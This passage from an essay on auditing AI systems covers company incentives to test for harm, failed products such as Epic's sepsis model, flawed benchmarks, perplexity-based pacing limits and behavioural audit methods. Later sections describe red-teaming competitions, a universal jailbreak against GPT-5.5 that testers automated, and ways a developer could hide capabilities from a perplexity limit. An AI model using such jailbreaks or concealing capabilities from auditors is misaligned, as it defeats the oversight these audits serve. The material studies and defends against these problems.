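
Reporting also declined over time. The average score fell from 1.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for those released in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, and some quarters had only a handful of models, so the trend is noisy. The decline is clearest for environmental impact, where the average fell from 2.25 to 0.18 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Developers used to report this impact, so they evidently know how. One employee of a for-profit company told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing.

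Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why developers test what they do. One, who worked on model design at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This answer fits the externality argument almost exactly, but it is one person's view, and only five of the ten worked for companies that develop AI for profit. Others blamed a shortage of staff or the lack of good tests for most social impacts, problems that even a company that cared a great deal about harm could have.

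The study measured only what developers published, and they may have run other tests privately. It also left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so it provides evidence about ethical harms but little about misuse or loss of control. That omission may partly explain why Anthropic, which publishes a lot about catastrophic risk, averaged only 0.51, against 1.30 for Google.

The study also did not score how well developers report performance, which the comparison requires. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported on nine benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. It covered seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 for safety and responsible AI.

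Stanford HAI cautions that the companies do test for safety, through red teaming and other internal tests. But they rarely report the results on benchmarks that would let outsiders compare models. This is partly because harms are harder to measure in a standard way. A good math test works for any model, whereas a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a medical one.

Most tests on popular websites that rank AI models, such as Artificial Analysis and Arena, also measure performance in reasoning, coding, mathematics or images. Performance therefore already gets a good deal of free outside scrutiny, which slightly strengthens the case for auditing harm.

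### Safety research that also sells products

Companies' published research also gives some indication of what they focus on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by type of research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024, and all concerned ways to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers then asked whether each type of research would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators, or make its products more useful.

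The largest group, with 31 papers, was about training models on human feedback. In the basic version of this technique, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also does much to make chatbots pleasant to use. Delaney and colleagues found only three papers on stopping AI systems from seeking power. That work offers a company much less, because a system that pursues goals less persistently may also be worse at tasks such as managing a supply chain. They found no papers on the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

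Commercial incentives don't explain all of this research. The second-largest group, with 19 papers, covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Customers hardly notice such work, and its commercial benefits are indirect. Most of the papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies than the earlier study and includes harms that arise after release. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on adjusting and testing models before release. By the end of that period, only academics were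 paying attention to ethics and bias. Just 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, arguing that companies have reasons to avoid publishing research that might hurt sales or attract regulators. Their own figures only partly support this explanation. University researchers don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with those high-stakes matters. A better explanation for that figure may be that outsiders can't see the data on how people use AI products, which Strauss and colleagues also suggest. Companies have that data, so they don't have this excuse.

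By the study's counts, companies overall devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did (18% versus 13%). This may be partly because "reliability" includes work that makes a product better. The research record as a whole suggests that companies look much harder for problems when solving them also improves the product.

### The exception of toxic content

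Companies test more for toxic content, such as hate speech and descriptions of violence, than for any other social impact that Reuel and colleagues studied. One interviewee said that such content got "very intensive evaluation", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. This conflicts with a crude version of the externality argument, under which companies would neglect toxic content because it harms people other than the company.

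Companies do test for harm, because much of it also hurts them. An offensive reply is obvious to anyone who reads it, and a screenshot can show which company's chatbot wrote it. One academic interviewed for a study said that businesses focus on toxicity because corporate risk management already covers it, while bias and unequal performance affect a company's reputation less. Toxicity is also easier to measure than most social impacts, and training on human feedback reduces it while making the model more helpful.

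In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler and producing antisemitic abuse soon after an update relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI. Screenshots spread within hours, and xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

Grok also shows that concern for reputation isn't enough to protect everyone. xAI had relaxed the filters to make Grok sound more provocative, presumably because some users like that. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, the reports xAI published with its models had scored zero on all seven impacts.

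Bias in the hospital software was harder to spot than toxic output. No single risk score looked racist, so a newspaper couldn't have exposed the problem with a screenshot. Obermeyer and colleagues had to analyse almost 50,000 patients to find it. Bias in hiring software is also hard to spot, because a rejected applicant never sees how the tool scored anyone else. Toxicity and discrimination can both be serious, but a company is far more likely to suffer for toxicity.

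Broad categories can hide this difference. *Brainrot* (2026), a survey of the safety concerns behind seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, finds that "discrimination and hate speech" has always been one of the industry's main concerns. Reuel and colleagues scored the two separately, as bias and sensitive content, and found that half of the developers' reports omitted sensitive content and two-thirds omitted bias. A company can therefore truthfully list discrimination and hate speech as a priority while doing most of its testing on hate speech.

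### Business customers

Companies that sell AI to other businesses may also have to care about harms the public never hears about. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial case for safety at the White House in September 2026, saying "Safety is how trust is earned" as six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this is likely to be true. In Tsoy's model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation and the supplier isn't liable. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then pay for more safety training of their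 own, and they compete for customers.

The supplier gains from safety even though it never pays for an accident, because the agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. But it has to share the gain with them. Suppose $6m of safety work would save the agencies $10m, and the two sides split the savings equally when they negotiate the fee. The supplier gets $5m, so it won't do the work, even though the industry as a whole would be $4m better off. (These figures simplify Tsoy's model, in which the split depends on each side's bargaining power.)

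Competition has a different effect on the agencies in Tsoy's model, which generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which helps it take business from its rivals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition doesn't always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have benefits. In Gan's model, by contrast, competition is dangerous because companies win by being early, and nobody pays them more for being careful.

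Business customers seem to be taking more interest in AI harms. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. They may have learned from experience, since half of the organizations that reported AI incidents in 2025 had three to five, up from 30% a year earlier. But a policy is much easier to adopt than a test, and the survey doesn't show how many of these businesses would refuse to buy an unsafe model.

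Customers also have reason to press a supplier only about harms that cost them money. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and counts an accident only if it costs the business money, through reputational damage or a penalty. If the travel chatbot gave worse answers to travelers who wrote in poor English, and nobody complained, the agencies would have no reason to pay for a better one.

### Lawsuits and regulators

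The law can make a company pay for harm that customers wouldn't notice or care about. In the earlier example, if a court raised the company's share of the harm from 10% to 25%, the $1m test would be worth running even without an auditor. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against developers of AI models in 2025. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, was facing lawsuits from people who said its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

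In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, according to *Scoop*, an article on the news site Axios (Curi, 2026). Curi's source said the commission asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make top AI executives testify. Such demands let the government gather evidence before a possible lawsuit.

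A company that expects demands like these has a reason to find its own problems early, but it may also have a reason not to write them down, because a record of a known danger could become evidence against it. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was weakest where bad results could create legal or reputational trouble, and suggested legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith.

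Enforcement also tends to come late. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the start of the investigation to scrutiny of previously non-public security incidents. And consumer-protection law is better suited to people who use a product than to bystanders, such as a company that someone else's AI has hacked.

Even strict liability would not be enough for the largest harms. Basu reports that in a leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A company worth $2 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most 10% of it, the same share as in the earlier illustration, but here no court could raise it. Insurance could increase what the company could pay, but nobody could compensate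 the victims of a disaster that killed most of them.

Direct regulation applies regardless of what a company can afford. Delaney and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models. Rules like this give companies a reason to run tests, but not necessarily difficult ones. A company that helps design the required test could make one that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Outside firms might do the same if developers prefer to hire evaluators with easier tests.

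### Where an outside audit adds most

Concerns about reputation, customers and the law do make companies look hard for some harms, so the claim that they don't look for harm is wrong. But these concerns mainly lead companies to look for harms that are visible, easy to trace and harmful to paying customers. They mostly don't lead companies to look for discrimination that nobody can see, injuries to bystanders or very large disasters. They therefore don't justify dividing an auditor's time evenly between performance and harm. Someone who accepts the argument should aim audits at those overlooked harms in particular, rather than at another test for rude output, which would usually add little.

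So far, outside researchers have not chosen their work this way. Of the 2,719 third-party results that Reuel and colleagues found, 1,388, or just over half, were about sensitive content, which is also the impact developers report on most often. None were about the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, which 92% of the developers' reports left out. Independence alone doesn't lead researchers to neglected subjects, because they also need data. They can test a chatbot for hate speech from any laptop, but only the developer knows whom it paid to label its data, where those people live and what they had to look at. Data on energy use can also be hard to get. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose a data centre's zip code, which makes it hard to work out the emissions.

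An audit does not necessarily add most where companies look least, because the auditor may not be able to see anything there either. Suppose an auditor can examine one of two possible harms. The company has never tested for the first, and there is a 30% chance that it is a serious problem, but without internal records the auditor would have only a 10% chance of detecting it. The company has tested for the second with a weak test, leaving a 15% chance of a serious problem, which the auditor would have a 60% chance of detecting. The auditor would therefore find a serious problem 3% of the time by examining the first harm and 9% of the time by examining the second. With access to the company's records, the chance of detecting the first might also rise to 60%, and the auditor would then find it 18% of the time.

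The invented numbers illustrate two qualifications to the argument. Companies' own tests can leave a lot for an auditor to find, especially if the company had a reason to make the tests easy. For harms that only insiders can see, an audit is worth little unless the auditor can get the company's records and talk to its staff. Premise 4 would be more accurate if it said that an audit adds most when a serious problem is likely to have escaped the company's tests or stayed inside the company, and the auditor has a realistic chance of finding it.

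## Why performance may need outside auditing too

Companies make money from sales, and a product can sell well without working well. This weakens a premise of the argument for auditing harm, that companies already measure performance because they make money from it. A vendor has good reason to find out how accurate its product is, since that helps it improve the product, but much less reason to tell customers about the faults it finds or to pay for a test that might embarrass it.

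### Products that do not work

Michigan once used software called MIDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products in use don't work, and that people who debate the ethics of AI tend to overlook this possibility. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, mostly check that the tool selects each group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely test whether the tool can identify good employees, so software that picked applicants at random would usually pass.

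The researchers drew 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a public database of AI incidents and controversies and sorted them into four main types of failure.

Some AI systems are built to do impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system that they said could predict whether someone was a criminal from a photograph of their face, "with no racial bias". Even an unbiased system couldn't do this, because a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal. Other tasks are impossible in practice. Software that predicts where crime will happen needs accurate records of past crime, but police records also reflect which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

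In 2011, Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some people's allowances suddenly fell, the state called the formula a trade secret and disclosed it only after a lawsuit. The formula was poorly engineered. Its developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of errors, then based the formula on the rest.

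**Failures after deployment.** The accuracy of facial recognition depends heavily on the quality of the photograph. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches. Even if the vendor had tested its product honestly, the results could have been a poor guide to how well it would work there.

Vendors may fail to tell customers which settings their software needs to perform well. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default setting, to compare photos of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence before accepting a match, but its promotional material had used 80% or 85%. At least one police customer said it hadn't known to change the default.

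These cases show that AI products can fail badly in many ways, but not how often they do, because the database collects controversies and leaves out software that works without incident. Raji and colleagues also called the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", which is harder to defend now because OpenAI's systems were attacking another company four years later. But their main point doesn't depend on how capable the best models are, since a state agency can still buy a bad fraud detector even when other AI systems can prove famous theorems.

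Safety researchers have accepted at least part of the case for outside audits of performance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by Bengio, lists "product functionality issues" among the risks from malfunctions, alongside bias and loss of control.

### Why buyers can't easily check

Customers can't always tell whether an AI product works, so they may keep buying ones that don't. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and a government department may not have anyone who can judge the software. Even a well-resourced buyer can take years to find out. The cancer centre MD Anderson spent $62 million on IBM's Watson before cancelling the project with no results.

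After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for foreign students in Britain, the testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test on someone else's behalf. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, couldn't validate these results and didn't at first ask an independent expert to, but it began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%, which would mean between about 340 and 10,000 mistakes among the tests classified as invalid.

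When buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose a good hiring tool is worth $100,000 to an employer and costs $80,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. If half the tools are good and employers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $65,000. Vendors of good tools would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Employers then realise that only bad tools remain, and the price falls to $30,000.

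More generally, if *g* is the share of good tools, employers will pay up to $30,000 + $70,000 × *g*. This covers the cost of a good tool only if *g* is at least five-sevenths, or about 71%, so vendors of good tools can survive only in a market where most products are already good.

A trustworthy audit would fix this. If it cost $10,000, the vendor of a good tool could pay for it, charge $100,000 for the tool and still make a $10,000 profit. This partly supports the argument for auditing harm, because vendors may pay for performance audits themselves and leave publicly funded auditors free for other work. But buyers would have to trust an auditor whom the vendor chose and paid.

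Buyers also have to care whether a product is accurate. By one estimate, nine out of ten American landlords use automated reports on prospective tenants, which are cheap and fast but not always accurate. One report included a false arrest record for Davone Jackson, who spent nearly a year in a motel room with a 9-year-old daughter. The landlord could rent to someone else. When a product's mistakes harm people who didn't buy it, poor performance is an externality too, and better-informed buyers won't necessarily demand a more accurate one.

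### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals care about quality more than most buyers do, but they have also relied on software that performed much worse than its maker reported. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that continually scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis do better if they get antibiotics early. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external test of it in 2021.

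The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the probability that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

| At the score the hospital used for alerts | Stays |
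|---|---|
| Sepsis, and the model gave an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 1,709 |
| No sepsis, but the model gave an alert | 6,128 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before relying on it, which may explain some of the gap. The study also defined sepsis differently than Epic had when developing the model, and results at one hospital may not apply elsewhere. But a hospital that trusted Epic's figures would have been badly misled. An auditor who only compared racial groups could have missed the problem, because a model can perform about equally badly for all of them.

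The university was one of Epic's customers, so this wasn't a third-party audit. The university could test the model because it had patient records and researchers who knew how to use them. Many of the other hospitals that bought the model would have struggled to do the same.

### Benchmarks that stop working

Buyers of general-purpose models usually can't run a study like Michigan's for every task, so they rely on benchmarks, which can mislead. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers found that this wasn't true when judges saw whole documents instead of isolated sentences.

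A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. For each problem, a model receives a description and the code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 problems and discarded the bad ones, and developers were soon quoting scores on it whenever they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop quoting these scores.

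OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. Some tests rejected correct fixes, for example by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. If no model could pass the faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

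The other fault pushed scores up. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which means it had seen them in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31, but it could account for apparent progress on that scale.

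Outside testing solves only part of this problem. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new set of results because the labs hadn't reported them themselves. An independent run prevents a company from choosing flattering settings, but the model can still repeat answers it has memorised. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports the research group's own tests, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". An auditor would ideally search the model's training data for the answers, but few outsiders can do this.

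In the companies' defence, a developer, OpenAI, exposed these faults. It had a reason beyond marketing to want an accurate measure, because it also used this kind of coding test in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking potentially dangerous capabilities. The same misleading score could therefore have affected both a customer's choice of model and OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous its models were becoming.

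### Verifying a slowdown

Capability has since become even more central to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on AI companies in September to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of the plan's three steps was a commitment, which was that Anthropic would let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. The other two steps depended on everyone else.

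Evaluators with that kind of access could check whether a company was really slowing down. Otherwise each company would have to trust its rivals, and one that secretly kept going would gain on the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that staff of AI companies wrote a letter in July calling for ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Anthropic also said that a pause would need a credible way to show that the labs had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubted that Anthropic wanted one. An audit could only make an agreement to slow down less dependent on trust, since it can't make an unwilling company agree.

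An auditor would also need something to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The text is first cut into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

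If a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is called the "loss".

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

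Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply included Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training rewards the model for, say, solving a science problem or writing working code.

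Loss can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on perplexity would hardly have affected OpenAI's progress over that period.

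Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much a limit on pretraining would help. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Lorica notes that Anthropic also warned that a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make the limit less effective.

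Perplexities reported by different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one company's software splits it into 200 tokens and the other's into 250. The average loss per token is then 2.5 for one model and 2.0 for the other, so their perplexities are about 12.2 and 7.4. This particular problem is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

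Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would spot this trick at once. To catch subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

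They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, since a flawed standard could improve with time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump very quickly.

Auditors could instead check how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition of this work. They want it to be simple enough for experts to agree on how to apply it, and hard for companies to evade by relabelling what they do. Auditors could also test capabilities directly, but METR's staff find this increasingly difficult, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty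 and colleagues, 2026).

### What auditors can still leave to companies

People who want audits to focus on harm can accept almost all of this. They care about the sepsis model because it missed sick patients, and about a capability limit because crossing it might be dangerous. Neither concern requires an auditor to find out whether a product makes money. Westover and Sheffield's definition makes a similar distinction by excluding narrow product development from the work that a slowdown would restrict.

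On this view, auditors should check whether a system has dangerous capabilities and, if its failures could seriously hurt someone, whether it is fit for its purpose. They can ignore its revenue, its popularity with users and any small lead over rivals on a leaderboard. A hospital can check for itself whether sepsis software saves nurses time, but an auditor should find out how many sepsis cases it misses.

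Many of the failures that hurt only the buyer have remedies other than auditing. Raji and colleagues point out that American law already prohibits deceptive claims about products, and that a buyer can often recover roughly the price of one that doesn't work. They also concede that companies have a profit motive to make their products work, so they already have many tools for monitoring performance. The law was less helpful to people hurt by software they hadn't bought. They could in principle sue over a defective product, but as of 2022 no such case over software had ended in a verdict for the injured person.

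A critic could object that this reply succeeds by counting poor performance as a harm whenever it matters. That is largely true for software that diagnoses patients, detects fraud or screens tenants, because almost any serious mistake hurts someone. Auditors of such systems therefore cannot leave accuracy to the vendor. Leaving it to the vendor is much easier to defend for a tool that writes advertisements, because the customer can read the result and the worst outcome is usually a bad advertisement.

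An auditor of decision software who has collected the outcomes needed to compare error rates between groups can calculate the overall error rate from the same data, so checking accuracy takes little extra time. Verifying a limit on frontier models would take much more work, because auditors would have to examine how the company trains them.

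## Auditing a system by testing its behaviour

An auditor with only black-box access can learn a good deal by testing how a system behaves, and some of these tests don't need the company's permission. The tests differ in what they can prove, and one that reliably reveals problems may be nearly useless for showing that a system has none.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

The simplest test of a tool that makes decisions compares how often it selects members of each group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, and the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.60. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is a sign of possible discrimination,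 so this tool would fail. New York City's law on hiring software also uses the impact ratio.

The ratio doesn't account for chance. A tool that selects 4 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.50, which looks even worse. But if the employer had picked six of the 20 people at random, one sex would have got at least two more places than the other 63% of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of 16 people or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. When the numbers are large, a tool can pass even though chance can't plausibly explain the gap. One that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.90, although it selects 500 fewer women.

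The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Some tools only screen out unsuitable applicants. If one of them passes 99% of men and 95% of women, its impact ratio is 0.96, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

Auditors who compare selection rates by sex and then by race can miss discrimination against people of a particular race and sex. For example, a tool might select 20% of Black women, 20% of white men, 40% of Black men and 40% of white women. If equal numbers applied from each group, the ratio of selection rates would be 1.0 in both comparisons, even though the tool selects Black women at half the rate of white women.

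A low impact ratio shows that outcomes differ, but not why. If more of the men had the experience the job requires, a fair tool might also produce a ratio of 0.60. A ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove fairness either, because a tool that ignored one group's better qualifications could produce it. The method works best as a simple first check that helps an auditor decide what to investigate further.

### Paired tests, simulated users and donated data

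To find out why outcomes differ, an auditor can change one thing at a time. In the old résumé experiment, that thing is the name. The auditor then looks at the pairs of résumés the tool treated differently. Here are invented results for 500 pairs:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tool passed both résumés | 150 |
| Tool passed neither | 300 |
| Tool passed only the one with a white-sounding name | 35 |
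| Tool passed only the one with a Black-sounding name | 15 |

If names made no difference, the 50 mismatched pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur less than 1% of the time. Yet the tool passed 185 résumés with white-sounding names and 165 with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.89, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The paired test is more sensitive because differences in qualifications can't affect the result.

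Some tools always give the same text the same score. If such a tool gives different scores to two résumés that differ only in the name, that one pair proves the name affected the result, but the auditor still needs many pairs to show that the tool usually favours the same group. Tools built on language models can score the same résumé differently each time, so the auditor should also run each résumé several times.

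A paired test can miss discrimination that works through information other than the attribute being varied. The hospital software was not given patients' race, so two records that differed only in race would have received identical scores, and the auditor would have found no discrimination. A hiring tool that is not given applicants' names could likewise penalise them for their postcode or for having attended a women's college.

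Some systems adapt to each user, so auditors need to imitate a user's history of behaviour instead of a single application. To find out whether a video platform recommends harmful material to children, an auditor could create 50 accounts with a stated age of 13 and 50 with a stated adult age. A program would play the same videos on all 100 accounts and record what the platform recommended next. Any consistent difference must come from the stated age. But the experiment can't show how many real children see such material, because children don't watch videos the way the program plays them. Platforms may also forbid fake accounts or detect and block them.

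Auditors can also study what real users watch by collecting data from volunteers. In Mozilla's RegretsReporter project (2021), people installed a browser extension and reported YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported. However, the volunteers chose to take part and may not resemble other users. The 71% also means little unless we know what share of all the videos they watched came from recommendations.

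### Safety benchmarks and red teaming

A chatbot may get requests on any subject, so auditors also need to test how it handles dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, from tests of specific capabilities. Even a well-meant request can lead to harm, since a wrong answer could injure someone who asks for the right dose of a drug.

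A safety benchmark counts a model's bad responses to a fixed set of such requests. This makes models easy to compare, but a fixed list can't include an attack that nobody has thought of yet. People also dispute whether the scores measure safety at all. Red teaming is more open-ended. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s account of its first year of testing, describes two versions. An expert may work through the steps of a particular crime and see where the model helps, or may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model will go. Red teaming gives deeper insight than a benchmark but takes so much effort that testers usually try each scenario only once.

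The AI security startup Gray Swan gets around the shortage of experts by paying members of the public to attack models in competitions. It publishes its safety results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports 157,308 successful attacks out of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. In the competition that ended on 27 November 2026, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

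An attacker can keep trying, so even a 0.3% success rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.3%, this is 26% after 100 attempts and 95% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because skilled attackers learn from their failures and unskilled ones may repeat the same failed trick. Only 1,179 of Gray Swan's 4,508 participants broke a model.

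One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A thousand failures prove only that these people didn't find one in the time they had.

### Tests before and after safeguards

A model may be harmless because it doesn't know how to help a criminal or because it refuses to. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors need to test the model both without its safeguards and with them to tell these apart. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if someone got past the safeguards or stole the model. The second shows how hard the safeguards are to get past.

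Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models that have since been superseded. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' knowledge with chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough that the models would not refuse them. They then rewrote the questions as requests that a person building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

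| | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 showed about the same level of knowledge, so they would have looked equally dangerous on a knowledge test alone. Testing only compliance would have made o1 and Gemini look alike, although o1 would have been more useful to a criminal who got past its refusals. The knowledge test matters far more for an open-weight model, because people who download it can remove its safeguards.

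The second test is only as good as the attack it uses. When AISI examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single pattern of attack that gets past safeguards on many different requests. They then built software to apply the pattern automatically throughout long conversations. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) uses this case to argue that claiming a model resists expert misuse requires testing it against the strongest attack an expert could credibly mount on a stated budget. A test with simple prompts supports only the claim that the model resists them.

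### Testing for dangerous abilities

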